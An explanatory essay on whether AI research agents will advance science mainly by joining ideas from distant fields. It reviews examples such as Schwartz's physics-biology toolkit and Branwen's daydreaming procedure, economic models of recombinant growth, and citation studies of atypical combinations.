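# Will AI research agents advance science mainly by connecting distant fields?

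## What the question means and why it is asked

Large language models learn from text that covers nearly every branch of science, while most human researchers know one branch well and its neighbours in part. Some scientists and commentators therefore expect AI to advance science mainly by joining ideas from fields whose members rarely read each other. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this expectation with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in an interview of 8 August 2023 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, 2023). He asked why models that had memorised almost all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a cure. His premise no longer holds, because Anthropic's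 model Claude Fable 5.2 has since solved two open problems in theoretical physics (Anthropic, *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes*, 2026).

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei admitted that he had no real answer. He granted that models were already better than people at remembering facts and drawing connections, but guessed that discovery also takes a fairly high level of skill, which the models of 2023 lacked. Biology seemed to him the most promising field because biologists have to know a great many things, whereas physicists have to think and come up with a formula.

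In 2023, the economist Alex Tabarrok quipped that the models had probably made such connections but nobody had asked for them. By February 2025, in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, he was less sure, and he relayed Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer. That June, RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) still reported no known case of a language model turning its training data into a new conceptual discovery. Models now do make discoveries, but it remains an open question whether they make them by connecting distant fields or in some other way.

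### Terms

An AI research agent is a language model that carries out several steps of research, such as reading, proposing ideas, running experiments or writing proofs, with little human direction. *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey by Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), covers such systems, in which the result of one experiment informs the choice of the next.

Recombination means making a new idea by joining existing ones. Most research does some of this, usually with closely related ideas. In cross-field recombination, the ideas come from research communities that seldom read or cite each other.

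Human scientists have also connected distant fields, as they did with technology from the Hubble Space Telescope. A manufacturing flaw in the telescope's main mirror badly degraded its first images, and *HST image processing* (Gonsalves and Nisenson, 1991) reviewed the algorithms that astronomers used to restore them. A few years later, the institute that runs the telescope's science joined Johns Hopkins University and a cancer centre at Georgetown University to try astronomical image processing on mammograms. According to Physics Today's *Astronomical Image Processing May Improve Breast Cancer Diagnostics* (1995), they hoped to pick out microcalcifications, tiny deposits of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer. The magazine reported no clinical success. NASA's *Hubble Technology Detected Science Writer's Breast Cancer* describes a separate transfer that did reach patients,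 in which digital imaging technology developed for Hubble was used in systems that guide a biopsy needle to suspicious tissue.

Distance is how unlike two ideas or fields are. Researchers measure it by how often the fields cite each other, how much wording their papers share, or how far apart a language model places them in its internal map of meanings. These measures can disagree, so a finding about "distant" ideas depends on which one was used. For example, astronomy and breast screening are presumably far apart by citation and vocabulary, but they are close for someone who writes image-processing software, because both involve finding small bright specks in a noisy picture.

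### The case for the thesis

As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they reach the frontier (economists call this the burden of knowledge), and most respond by specialising. The economist Robin Hanson calculated in a 2026 post on the blog Overcoming Bias that someone who knows N fields can look for useful transfers between N(N−1)/2 pairs of fields. That gives 1,225 pairs for 50 fields and 4,950 for 100. Of the 1,225 pairs, a specialist in one field can work on none, someone who has mastered three fields can work on 3, and a model that has read all 50 can in principle work on all of them.

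Hanson, who credits most of his own contributions to carrying tools from one field to another, gives two reasons why academia neglects the intersections between fields. First, every field has an expert version, which its members use among themselves, and a public version for outsiders. When somebody brings the expert version of field A into field B, people in B resist it wherever it differs from the public version they know. Second, the organisers of an event on A and B invite the most eminent people from each field and tend to pass over those who specialised in the overlap. Hanson concludes that beliefs in distant fields have long contradicted each other. He proposes that language models search pairs of distant fields for conflicting beliefs, replace them with consistent ones, and repeat the process on the improved set. He concedes that the models may not yet reason well enough to do this.

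The formula counts 1,225 pairs to search but doesn't show how many hold anything useful. One reader who replied on Overcoming Bias argued that most transfers carry over only the public version of a field, without the conditions under which its experts trust it. This reader said that knowledge has come from borrowed tools that almost work, when forcing them to work produces a new concept, and doubted that language models could yet do this unaided. Another pointed out that academics already don't listen to their interdisciplinary colleagues, so a model that found a contradiction between two fields might fare no better. A third was more hopeful, and took an OpenAI model's result on the unit distance problem in geometry as a sign that models already join distant ideas within mathematics.

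*BootLoops*, by the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026), describes a collection of programs that a language model, Claude, operates and extends. Its main example connects particle physics to evolutionary biology. Biologists compare candidate evolutionary trees using the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that a statistical model gives to the observed data, averaged over all possible values of the model's parameters. They usually estimate it by random sampling, and the error bars are themselves estimates. Particle physicists evaluate Feynman integrals to predict the outcome of collisions, and have developed methods for reducing thousands or even millions of these integrals to a small set. For count data under a certain class of models, the evidence is an integral of the same mathematical kind, so the physicists' methods work on it too. The programs can therefore return the evidence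 as an exact fraction for many models. They compute every number, while Claude plans the calculation and writes new programs where none exist.

Schwartz describes the wider ambition as filling in the "convex hull" of science. If every known result is a point, the convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that encloses them all, and everything inside it combines things people already know. Schwartz leaves aside the separate project of pushing the boundary outwards. On this view, the hull is enormous because it contains every pairing of one field's method with another field's question, and for many pairings hardly anyone knows both the method and the question.

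This evidence is limited because Anthropic funded the project and the paper on the toolkit reports results mainly for Feynman integrals, leaving most of the applications in other fields to companion papers. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) is more informative. It reports that Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields, but at first these were often technically correct and scientifically unremarkable. Schwartz had to bring in experts from those fields to steer the work towards questions they cared about. Choosing among the connections took research taste, meaning judgement about which problems and approaches are worth pursuing, and in this project much of that came from people.

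*Building an AI Polymath*, by the astrophysicist Shirley Ho (2026), argues that scientific AI has copied the divisions of human science, with one model for proteins and another for chemistry. Ho argues that reading papers will not overcome these divisions, and that a polymathic model must also learn from the raw output of telescopes, sensors and medical scanners. Ho grants that nobody has a rigorous measure of how much knowledge a model transfers from one discipline to another. One could test this by training a model on field A and then field B, and comparing it with a model trained on B alone with the same computing power. In small tests of this sort in fluid dynamics, training first on biological fluids or ocean simulations improved a model's work on aerodynamics or astrophysics. But all fluids flow according to closely related laws, so these tests show transfer between fields that are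 mathematically close, even if they belong to distant departments.

### A procedure for finding connections

A model that has read everything does not thereby compare everything with everything else. The essayist Gwern Branwen takes this to be part of the answer to Patel's question. People have idle thoughts in which unrelated memories meet, whereas a language model does the task in its prompt and stops. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Branwen proposes a background process to fill the gap:

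1. A program draws two concepts at random from a large store.
2. A language model, the generator, looks for a connection between them that is not obvious, such as a hypothesis, an analogy or a research question.
3. A second model, the critic, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Results that score well go back into the store, where later draws can pair them with other concepts.

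The scheme works only if judging an idea is easier than producing one, as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. The fourth step lets the finds build on each other, because adding one item to a store of N items creates N new pairs. The program also doesn't need to draw three or four concepts at once, since a good pair becomes a single item that can be combined with a third concept.

Cost is the main obstacle, because almost all pairs are useless. A store of one million facts contains about 500 billion pairs. Checking only the pairs that look promising would save money, but the most valuable connections may be the ones that look least likely beforehand. Branwen also notes that a pair may need rechecking once the system has learned something that makes it interesting. Using human thought as a guide, Branwen estimates the extra expense at up to about 20 times that of ordinary use, and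 calls it a "daydreaming tax" that few users would pay for an occasional insight. A second difficulty, which Branwen mentions only in passing, is that a search over billions of candidates will turn up bad ideas that the critic wrongly accepts, so the reliability of the third step limits the value of the whole procedure.

The random draw in the first step may matter more than it seems. Rahaman (2026) argues in *The Alien Space of Science* that a language model simply asked for novel ideas recombines ideas from well-populated areas of the literature, and so inherits the habits of the researchers who wrote it. Rahaman's alternative splits papers into small conceptual units and scores each combination on whether it makes sense and whether any existing community is in a position to propose it. It then favours combinations that make sense but that no community is likely to reach. If Rahaman is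 right, exposure to many fields gives a model the material to connect them but no tendency to try.

### Comparative advantage and the word "mainly"

Even if AI research agents turn out to be very good at connecting fields, it would not follow that they should spend their time on it, because they may be very good at other things too. Economists handle such cases with the concept of comparative advantage. A worker's comparative advantage is the task at which its lead over another worker is greatest, or its lag smallest. Invented figures for what an agent and a human researcher could each produce in a week, if they did only one kind of work, can illustrate the idea.

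| Worker | Connections between fields | Deep results within one field |
|---|---|---|
| AI research agent | 20 | 5 |
| Human researcher | 1 | 2 |

The agent is better at both, but its lead is twentyfold in connecting and only two-and-a-half-fold in deep work, so connecting is its comparative advantage. Suppose a laboratory with one agent and one researcher needs 20 deep results over ten weeks. If the researcher does all the deep work, the agent can spend the full ten weeks connecting and make 200 connections. If the agent does the deep work, it needs four weeks and makes 120 connections in the other six, to which the researcher adds 10. The laboratory therefore makes 70 more connections when the researcher does the deep work, even though the agent is better at it.

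"Mainly" adds a claim about the share of AI's valuable results that come from connecting. Comparative advantage determines who should do any connecting, but not how much of it is worth doing. If, in the example, 1 connection in 100 proves valuable and 1 deep result in 10 does, a week of the agent's time yields 0.2 valuable results from connecting or 0.5 from deep work. A laboratory that wanted as many valuable results as possible would keep the agent on deep work. None of the agent's valuable results would then come from connecting, even though connecting remained its comparative advantage. Connecting would be the better use of the agent's time only if more than 2.5 connections in 100 proved valuable.

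A great deal therefore depends on that rate. RAND's commentary gives a reason to expect it to be low: chaining several well-known facts into a new and correct one is not very hard, but finding a result that is interesting and important is. Schwartz's first batch of connections fits this. The number of agents matters too, since comparative advantage determines the division of labour only while agents' time is scarce. A laboratory that can run a thousand copies of an agent cheaply has less reason to reserve deep work for people.

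### Rival explanations

Even a long record of discoveries by AI would not show that breadth of knowledge produced them, because patience and a large number of attempts could also do so. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz) describes how Claude went through more than 110 drafts of a theoretical physics paper and finished in two weeks what usually takes a year, with an expert checking for errors throughout. Anthropic's search for new enzyme systems took the same approach on a larger scale. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers set about 950 agents to work on a huge DNA database, and that after 21 hours the agents had flagged a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Nobody yet knows what the system does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports the objection that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and one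 biologist said his team had already found this pattern. Whatever its value, the find came from examining a great many sequences. If the number of attempts matters most, success should rise with the number of runs, and the results need not connect distant fields.

Depth of reasoning is another candidate. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to advance a calculation in his former subfield. Researchers knew in principle how to do it, but the labour involved seemed to put it out of reach. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) recounts that Claude carried the calculation to nine loops within about a month. Each additional loop is a finer and much harder level of approximation. The task lay inside a single specialism, though it is less clear how much of the result was due to reasoning and how much to persistence, which will often be hard to tell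 apart. The history of Patel's question also gives some support to depth. The models of 2023 had already read very widely and made no discoveries of note, so something other than wide reading had to improve before the discoveries came. That is compatible with Amodei's guess that a model needs both breadth and depth, in which case better reasoning may have made the breadth usable.

Easy testing could also explain much of AI's record. In mathematics, a computer can check whether a sufficiently precise proof is right, so a system can try thousands of bad ideas for each good one. In biology, each of those ideas would need an experiment. For this reason, RAND's commentary expected AI to make its easiest discoveries in pure mathematics. If ease of testing explains AI's successes, they should cluster where results are easy to check, whether the ideas involved come from neighboring or distant fields.

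In practice, these causes operate together. Branwen's procedure needs breadth to fill the store, a vast number of attempts to work through the pairs, and a critic efficient enough to judge them all. A discovery that joins two distant fields is therefore weak evidence for the value of breadth itself, since a system that made many attempts and had a good checker might have reached an equally valuable result within one field. Stronger evidence would come from running the same model twice, with the same number of attempts and the same checker, once with the literature of every field and once with that of a single field.

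## What economic models say about combining distant ideas

Economists have modelled invention as recombination since the 1990s. Their models separate four quantities that the argument from breadth conflates: how many combinations exist, how many a researcher can see, how many anyone has the resources to test, and how far apart the combined ideas are. The models show which assumptions lead to the conclusion that AI will mainly join distant fields, but they do not measure what AI does in practice.

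### More combinations than anyone can test

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares the growth of knowledge to the work of an agricultural research station, which crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones and then uses those in later crosses. In the same way, an idea made by combining two others can itself be combined with more ideas.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on the site New Things Under the Sun, illustrates this with numbers. A stock of 100 ideas contains 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of pairs are useful, testing them all adds 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and testing those adds about 61 more. Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds and then accelerates sharply. The sixth round has 1.6 million untested pairs and the seventh has 153 million. If each test costs $1 million, the entire US economic output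 of 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests, more than enough for the sixth round but far too few for the seventh. From then on, the number of new ideas depends on how many tests people can pay for. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit to growth lies less in generating new ideas than in processing potential ones into usable form.

This is a problem for the view that AI's value lies in seeing more connections. Suppose that in the seventh round people use all their testing capacity on 21 million random pairs and find 210,000 useful ideas. An AI research agent that proposed another 153 million pairs of the same quality would leave that number unchanged. An agent that raised the share of useful pairs among those tested to 2 percent would double it, as would one that halved the cost of a test. The number of pairs between fields, which Hanson's formula counts, therefore matters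 only while there is spare capacity to test them.

The example also assumes that the useful share always stays at 1 percent. Weitzman showed that growth can stop if combining ideas gets harder as they pile up, and can keep accelerating if it gets easier. The economist Charles Jones treats each combination as a recipe whose productivity is a random draw. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates his model with a normal distribution centred on zero. When the best known recipe has a productivity of 0, one new combination in two improves on it. At 1 the figure is about one in six, and at 5 it takes more than 3 million combinations to find one improvement. Improvements rapidly become harder to find, but the number of combinations also grows rapidly, and the two can balance to give steady exponential growth. This balance requires that researchers sort through the combinations using almost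 no resources and spend money only on the promising ones. If sorting does use up resources, progress slows, so in this model too, sorting well matters more than having more combinations.

### What specialists leave unexamined

Another economist, Benjamin Jones, argued in 2009 that the burden of knowledge makes it harder for individuals to know enough to find useful combinations. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) cite the rising age at which people receive doctorates and the growth of research teams as signs of this burden. They model it by assuming that one researcher can reach A^φ of the world's A ideas, where φ is between 0 and 1. With φ at 0.5, a researcher can reach 100 ideas out of 10,000, or 1 percent. When the stock grows to a million, the researcher can reach 1,000, ten times as many but only 0.1 percent of the total.

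The formula can be used to calculate how many pairs of ideas specialists miss. Suppose that 100 specialists divide 10,000 ideas between them, 100 each, with no overlap. Each specialist knows both ideas in 4,950 pairs, so together they cover 495,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs, or about 1 percent. In every other pair, the two ideas are known by different specialists. With a million ideas divided equally among 1,000 specialists, coverage falls to about 0.1 percent.

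Teams fill some of these gaps. If two of the 100 specialists work together, they gain 10,000 pairs that neither had alone. But in Agrawal and colleagues' model, a team can form only if its organiser already has a relationship with every member. If an organiser has a 10 percent chance of knowing any given researcher in a community of 50, the average feasible team has about 4.5 people. A specialist in an unrelated field is presumably less likely than a close colleague to be among them.

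An AI model avoids much of this. Each human newcomer has to start learning from the beginning, but a model's long and expensive training happens once, covers all fields together, and carries over to every copy. In the formula, a model trained on everything has a φ close to 1 and can reach the 99 percent of pairs that the specialists miss.

This is economic theory's strongest argument for cross-field recombination by AI. But it treats knowledge of an idea as all or nothing, so it overstates what an AI can do if it only partly understands some fields. Like Hanson's formula, it also counts pairs of ideas without showing how many are worth combining, and specialists may have had good reason to leave many of them alone.

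### Access to knowledge and prediction of what will work

The main contribution of Agrawal and colleagues was to separate two ways in which AI could help. It could give researchers access to more ideas, or it could predict which combinations of ideas will work. In their model, researchers can combine any number of ideas at once. A set of n ideas has 2^n subsets, so a researcher who can reach A^φ ideas has Z = 2^(A^φ) possible combinations. The number of discoveries the researcher makes in each period is

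β × (Z^θ − 1) / θ

Here β is a general productivity factor. The exponent θ, which lies between 0 and 1, reflects how well researchers can find valuable combinations. As θ approaches 0, the expression becomes β × ln Z, which is proportional to the number of ideas within reach. To get the total, Agrawal and colleagues multiply by the number of researchers raised to a power λ of at most 1, since some researchers duplicate each other's discoveries.

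Doubling the ideas a researcher can reach from 10 to 20 raises the number of possible combinations from 1,024 to 1,048,576. If θ is 0, discoveries only double, from 6.9β to 13.9β. If θ is 0.5, they rise by a factor of 33, from 62β to 2,046β. Wide reading therefore helps a researcher, human or artificial, much more if that researcher can also tell which combinations deserve attention. If the AI models of 2023 were poor at this, the formula implies that they gained relatively little from their reading.

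Agrawal and colleagues wrote before language models were useful for research, and they illustrated the two kinds of help with separate products. Meta, a search tool for scientific papers, improved access, while Atomwise, which uses AI to predict which molecules might make good drugs, improved prediction. Current language models do some of both.

In the long run, access matters more than prediction in their model. Once growth has settled down, knowledge grows at the rate λn/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the population. With λ at 1 and the population growing by 1 percent a year, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.75 permanently raises the growth of knowledge from 2 to 4 percent a year. Better prediction speeds up growth only until it settles down. This result depends on Agrawal and colleagues' assumption that θ falls towards 0 as knowledge accumulates, because the number of combinations eventually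 overwhelms any search technology. If θ stayed even slightly above 0, growth would accelerate without limit.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that just 266 ideas have about 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could go through them all. But nearly all of those combinations involve dozens or hundreds of ideas, while most proposals for cross-field recombination join only two or three at a time. The same 266 ideas form only 35,245 pairs, which a language model could easily go through. The number of combinations is therefore a weaker objection to these proposals, and testing is likely to become their bottleneck well before search does.

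*AI in Science*, a later paper by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), treats testing as a separate stage of research. They multiply together the productivity of four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. If an AI research agent made generating ideas ten times as productive but overloaded laboratories so that testing became a tenth as productive, scientific output would not change. They also assume that effective judgement across the full range of scientific tasks will remain hard for AI for about ten years, so they treat AI as an aid to scientists rather than a replacement. That assumption limits how well their model applies to agents that work with little human direction.

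Neither paper accounts for the distance between ideas, so combining two neighbouring ideas counts for as much as combining astronomy with cancer screening. Two more recent models describe how researchers choose how far to reach and how AI changes that choice.

### AI that fills in between known results

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) arranges all possible questions along a line. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, and people are less certain of an answer the further its question is from a settled one. The AI in this model serves people who use research, such as doctors choosing a dose, rather than doing research itself. It perfectly answers every question between two settled ones if the gap between them is within its range. It can't help with wider gaps or with questions beyond the outermost settled ones. For example, if researchers know a drug's effects at only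 10 and 50 milligrams, an AI whose range covers that gap can predict the effect at 30 but not at 100.

Scientists choose how far beyond the frontier to aim, and their reward is the benefit to users. Without AI, answering a question at distance d is worth d − d²/(6q), where q is the largest uncertainty at which users will still act on an estimate. The first term is the benefit from the new questions that users can now estimate. The second is the harm from uncertainty in the middle of the gap between the frontier and the discovery, and it grows quickly as the gap widens. If research costs almost nothing, the best distance is 3q, where a discovery is worth 1.5q. With AI, a discovery within the AI's range is worth the full d, because no uncertainty remains.

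Setting q at 10 gives the following choices for AIs of different range.

| AI's range | Value of a discovery at the edge of that range | Value of the best discovery without AI's help | Distance scientists choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 15 | 40 |

Scientists ignore the weak AI, because a discovery within its range is worth less than the one they would make anyway. With the moderate AI, they do better by pulling back from 30 to 20, where users can get perfect answers for the whole gap. Only an AI with a range above 30 leads them to aim further out than they would without it. So as AI improves, it first reduces novelty and then increases it. Gans calls this "working to the AI".

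When research is more expensive, scientists aim somewhat closer even without AI, between 2q and 3q. Above a certain cost, AI no longer leads them to aim closer still, however capable it is. Gans expects drug testing to cost less than that, so AI could still shorten researchers' steps there. Researchers who would normally raise the dose by 50 to 70 percent between tests might ignore an AI that could bridge steps of 10 to 15 percent, take shorter steps to match one that could bridge 30 to 40 percent, and take longer steps only with one that could bridge 60 percent or more.

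Gans regards the shorter steps as a gain in efficiency because users get better answers, which is true of the immediate benefit. But Gans also considers a planner who accounts for how today's discoveries help later research. This planner would keep aiming further out until the AI's range was longer than the range at which scientists pull back. When the AI's range falls between those two points, scientists choose less novel work than would be best for society.

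The model also covers a wide gap between two settled questions, its closest equivalent to two separate fields. If the gap is at most twice the AI's range, one discovery in the middle lets the AI answer every remaining question in the gap. A gap three times the range takes two discoveries. In both cases people make the discoveries and the AI fills in the rest. This is nearly the opposite of the thesis that AI will connect distant fields, but it follows from how Gans defines AI. Gans's AI could fill in only the parts of Schwartz's convex hull where known results are already close together.

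### AI that makes distant combinations easier

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that use AI in their research and adds competition between them. The paper changed considerably between its versions of 31 March and 31 October 2026. The October model has four main parts.

A research project consists of many tasks, some of which AI performs. If AI does a task for a fifth of what a person would cost, automating half the tasks cuts the project's cost to 45 percent of its original level, and automating four-fifths cuts it to 28 percent.

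A project that combines distant ideas is less likely to succeed than one that combines close ones. AI improves the chances of both, and Bazzichi and colleagues assume that it helps distant combinations more, because it gives firms access to knowledge outside their specialties.

A successful firm has a monopoly on its improved product until another firm improves on it. Combining ideas that are further apart produces a larger improvement, although each additional step of distance adds less than the one before.

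Finally, a successful combination of distant fields makes it easier for everyone else to connect them. When physicists and economists created econophysics, which applies methods from physics to financial markets, the new field lay between physics and economics and shortened the path from each to the other. Rivals can use such shortcuts, so a firm that makes a distant combination also helps them displace it sooner.

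A firm reaches further until the gain from one more step no longer covers the loss. At that point

h(d) = s(d) + [u(d)/e(N)] × H/(r + H)

The left side, h, is the percentage gain in the quality of the product from a slightly longer reach. On the right, s is the percentage fall in the chance of success, and u is the percentage growth in the opportunities that success would create for others. The term e(N) reflects how much N competing firms interfere with each other, H is the rate at which all firms together produce innovations, and r is the rate at which firms discount future profits. The fraction H/(r + H) determines how much displacement affects the decision. If r is 10 percent a year, the fraction is one-third when innovations arrive at a rate of 5 percent a year and four-fifths when they arrive at 40 percent.

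Automation has two opposing effects on how distant a project firms choose. It lowers s, which leads firms to choose more distant projects. It also makes research cheaper, so more firms enter and innovation speeds up, which makes distant projects less attractive. In the baseline simulation, the chosen distance rises until AI performs about 80 percent of research tasks, then falls.

An example with invented figures shows both effects. A firm can attempt a near or a distant combination at the same cost. The near one has a 50 percent chance of success and would earn $3 million a year, while the distant one has a 10 percent chance and would earn $18 million a year. The firm discounts future profits at 10 percent a year. Rivals would displace a near success at a rate of 5 percent a year and a distant one at 10 percent, because a distant success gives them more to build on. A success is worth its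 yearly profit divided by the sum of the discount and displacement rates, which is $20 million for the near combination and $90 million for the distant one. Multiplying by the chances of success gives $10 million and $9 million, so the firm chooses the near combination.

AI then raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 percent for the near combination and from 10 to 15 percent for the distant one. If only this firm has AI, displacement rates stay the same and the distant combination becomes the better choice. If rivals get AI too and displacement quadruples, the near one is better again.

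| Situation | Near combination | Distant combination |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $10 million | $9 million |
| Only this firm has AI | $12 million | $13.5 million |
| All firms have AI, displacement four times as fast | $6 million | $5.4 million |

The two options are each worth $9 million when displacement is twice as fast as before. In this example, AI leads to more distant research only if displacement speeds up by less than that.

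This reversal depends on the shortcuts for rivals. If a distant success were no easier to displace than a near one, faster competition would reduce the value of both by the same proportion. The distant combination would still be worth $9 million in the last row, against $6 million for the near one. Bazzichi and colleagues prove more generally that if distant successes open no extra opportunities for others, the chosen distance always rises with automation.

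### What became of the collapse at full automation

The March version predicted that if AI performed all research tasks, firms would choose a distance of zero and knowledge would stop growing. The October version drops this prediction, and the chosen distance now declines at high levels of automation but remains above zero.

The old result came almost directly from the formula for what the March version calls AI power, m^φ × α^κ × (1 − α)^(1−κ). Here α is the share of tasks that AI performs, m is AI's productivity, and φ and κ are constants between 0 and 1 (this φ is unrelated to the one that Agrawal and colleagues use). In the simplest form of the March model, the chosen distance is proportional to AI power, so both fall to zero when α reaches 1 and the factor (1 − α) becomes zero. Bazzichi and colleagues included this factor to represent two risks of relying heavily on AI: that research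 concentrates on topics with plenty of data, and that firms with similar tools pursue the same ideas. Both risks are real, but the evidence they cited doesn't imply that AI becomes useless when it performs every task. The formula also implies, just as oddly, that firms relying entirely on people would never combine distant ideas, because AI power approaches zero as α does. Yet Edison developed his electric lighting network, the paper's own example of recombination, without AI.

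In the October version, the decline at high automation comes from competition instead. Faster innovation by rivals can raise the cost of distance only by a limited amount, because the fraction H/(r + H) can never exceed 1. The first small step away from existing products brings a very large percentage gain, so some distance is always worth choosing.

The two versions also differ on the effect of cheaper AI. In both, a steady fall in the price of AI draws in more firms and leads them to choose closer combinations. In the March version, knowledge therefore grows more slowly, while in the October version it grows faster because innovations arrive more often. The difference may be partly due to how growth is measured, since the March model advances one period with each innovation and the October simulations report growth per year. Under the October result, AI could speed up discovery a good deal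 while pushing firms away from distant combinations, so most of its contribution would be many small steps within fields.

The 80 percent figure is not a forecast, because Bazzichi and colleagues chose their parameters for illustration and did not fit them to data. When they varied the parameters one at a time, the rise and fall still appeared in most cases, but it disappeared when distant successes opened no extra opportunities and when firms interfered heavily with each other.

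### How much rests on the assumptions

Whether AI will advance science mainly by connecting distant fields depends heavily on whether it helps more with distant combinations than with close ones. Bazzichi and colleagues assume that it does. The March version builds this assumption into its formula for the chance of success, which falls exponentially with distance at a rate that AI reduces. If AI halves the rate from 1 to 0.5, the chance of success at distance 1 rises from 37 to 61 percent, a factor of about 1.6. At distance 3, it rises from 5 to 22 percent, a factor of about 4.5. The October version states the assumption explicitly.

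The result of the numerical example depends on this assumption. If AI instead multiplied both chances of success by 1.2, the near combination would be worth $12 million and the distant one $10.8 million, so the firm would stay with the near one even if no rival had AI. Gans assumes nearly the opposite, that AI works only across short gaps, and therefore finds that moderate AI discourages novelty. The two models' results differ largely because of these assumptions about what AI can do.

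The March version cites studies of pharmaceutical research in which AI helped most with drugs of medium novelty and was most useful to firms that knew their field deeply enough to weed out false positives. These findings don't fit the idea that AI becomes steadily more useful with distance or that it helps only with the most familiar ideas. The studies date from 2021 and 2024, so the systems they examined were much weaker than current AI research agents.

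The theory of recombinant growth also assumes that distant combinations bring larger advances. Li, Lin and Wu (2024) dispute this in *AI speeds up science, but scientists should guide its direction*. They distinguish ideas that add to existing ones, as satellite navigation did by joining satellites to radio, from ideas that replace existing ones, as relativity replaced Newton's mechanics. They found that over six decades, papers with unusual combinations of references became more common, while papers that displaced earlier work became rarer. They argue that recombination benefits from a large memory, whereas replacing a theory benefits from forgetting much of the earlier work and finding something simpler. If so, a system that remembers everything would be good at recombination but have no particular advantage in replacing theories. The argument about forgetting is speculative, and a trend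 in citations can't establish what limits an AI system. Still, the paper gives a reason to doubt that the most distant combinations are the most important discoveries.

The competitive part of the model applies better to companies than to universities. An academic scientist earns recognition for being first and doesn't lose it the way a firm loses its monopoly. The scientist's reputation usually grows when others build on a distant discovery. The competition that pushes firms back towards close combinations may therefore have a weak or even opposite effect in academic science, and AI might encourage more cross-field work there than in industry.

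People choose the research targets in both models of distance. In Gans's model, scientists choose them and AI helps the users of their findings. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, firms choose them and buy AI as an input. Neither model covers an AI research agent that picks its own problems. Such an agent has no monopoly to protect, so its choices would depend on its training and instructions, and Rahaman's work suggests that language models tend to choose well-populated areas when not told where to search. A laboratory could instruct its agents to search distant fields anyway. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how the agents' advantage over people in success rate differs between distant and nearby fields, and none of these economic models estimates that ratio.

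## What citation data show about unusual combinations in human science

The economic models don't specify how the chance of success changes with the distance between the ideas a researcher combines. Citation records give part of the answer for human science. A paper's references show which earlier work it draws on, and the number of later papers that cite it is a rough measure of its influence. Several groups have used these records to test whether papers that join unrelated sources have more influence than others. The best-known result is that the most successful papers are mostly conventional, with a small unusual part.

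### How to score a paper

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues reported that result in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), after analysing 17.9 million papers in the Web of Science, a large database of journal articles. They treated each journal as a body of knowledge and looked at which journals a paper cites together. A paper with 5 references has 10 pairs to compare, and one with 20 has 190.

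Raw counts can't show whether a pair is unusual, because two large journals will often turn up together by accident. Uzzi and colleagues therefore built a baseline for chance. A program swapped references between papers at random, while keeping the number of references in each paper, the number of citations each paper received and the spread of both over time. In the resulting networks, subject matter has no influence on who cites whom. For each pair of journals, the score is

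z = (observed count − average count in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks

A positive score means that papers cite the two journals together more often than chance would predict, and a negative score means that they do so less often, making the pair an atypical combination. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

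A paper's score comes from the scores of the journal pairs it cites. Suppose a 1990s paper on how birds navigate cites four papers in different ecology journals and one in a physics journal. Six of its ten pairs join two ecology journals. Suppose that year's papers cited each of these pairs 1,300 times, while the random networks averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Each pair then scores 120. The other four pairs join ecology to physics. If each was cited 10 times, against an expected 40 with the same standard deviation, each scores −3.

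Two numbers then describe the paper. The median of its ten scores, which represents its typical pairs, is 120. Half of all papers in the 1990s had a median above 99.5, so this one is in the more conventional half. The 10th percentile, which represents its most unusual pairs, is −3. This is below zero, so the paper also has what Uzzi and colleagues call high tail novelty.

If the author replaced one more ecology paper with a physics paper, six of the ten pairs would mix the two fields and the median would fall to −3. The paper would keep its novel tail but drop into the less conventional half. In longer reference lists, a few outside references are enough to create a novel tail. Two physics papers in a list of 20 produce 36 mixed pairs out of 190, or 19 percent.

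Pairs of journals from different disciplines are not always atypical, however. Pairs from the same discipline scored higher on average, but only 40.1 percent of pairs from different disciplines scored below zero in the 1990s. The rest joined disciplines whose work scientists already cited together regularly.

### Mostly conventional papers with an unusual part

Uzzi and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5 percent most cited over its first eight years. They sorted the papers published from 1990 to 2000 into four groups.

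| Bulk of the paper | Most unusual pairs | Share of all papers | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More conventional | Atypical | 6.7% | 9.11 |
| More conventional | Not atypical | 44% | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | Atypical | about a quarter | 5.33 |
| Less conventional | Not atypical | about a quarter | 2.05 |

Papers in the first group became hits at nearly twice the background rate of 5 in 100. Impact peaked among exceptionally conventional papers, those with a median score higher than that of 85 to 95 percent of all papers. An atypical tail raised impact at every level of conventionality, but papers that were otherwise familiar started from a higher baseline. If AI research agents work in the same way, they will need to master one field as well as bring something into it from another.

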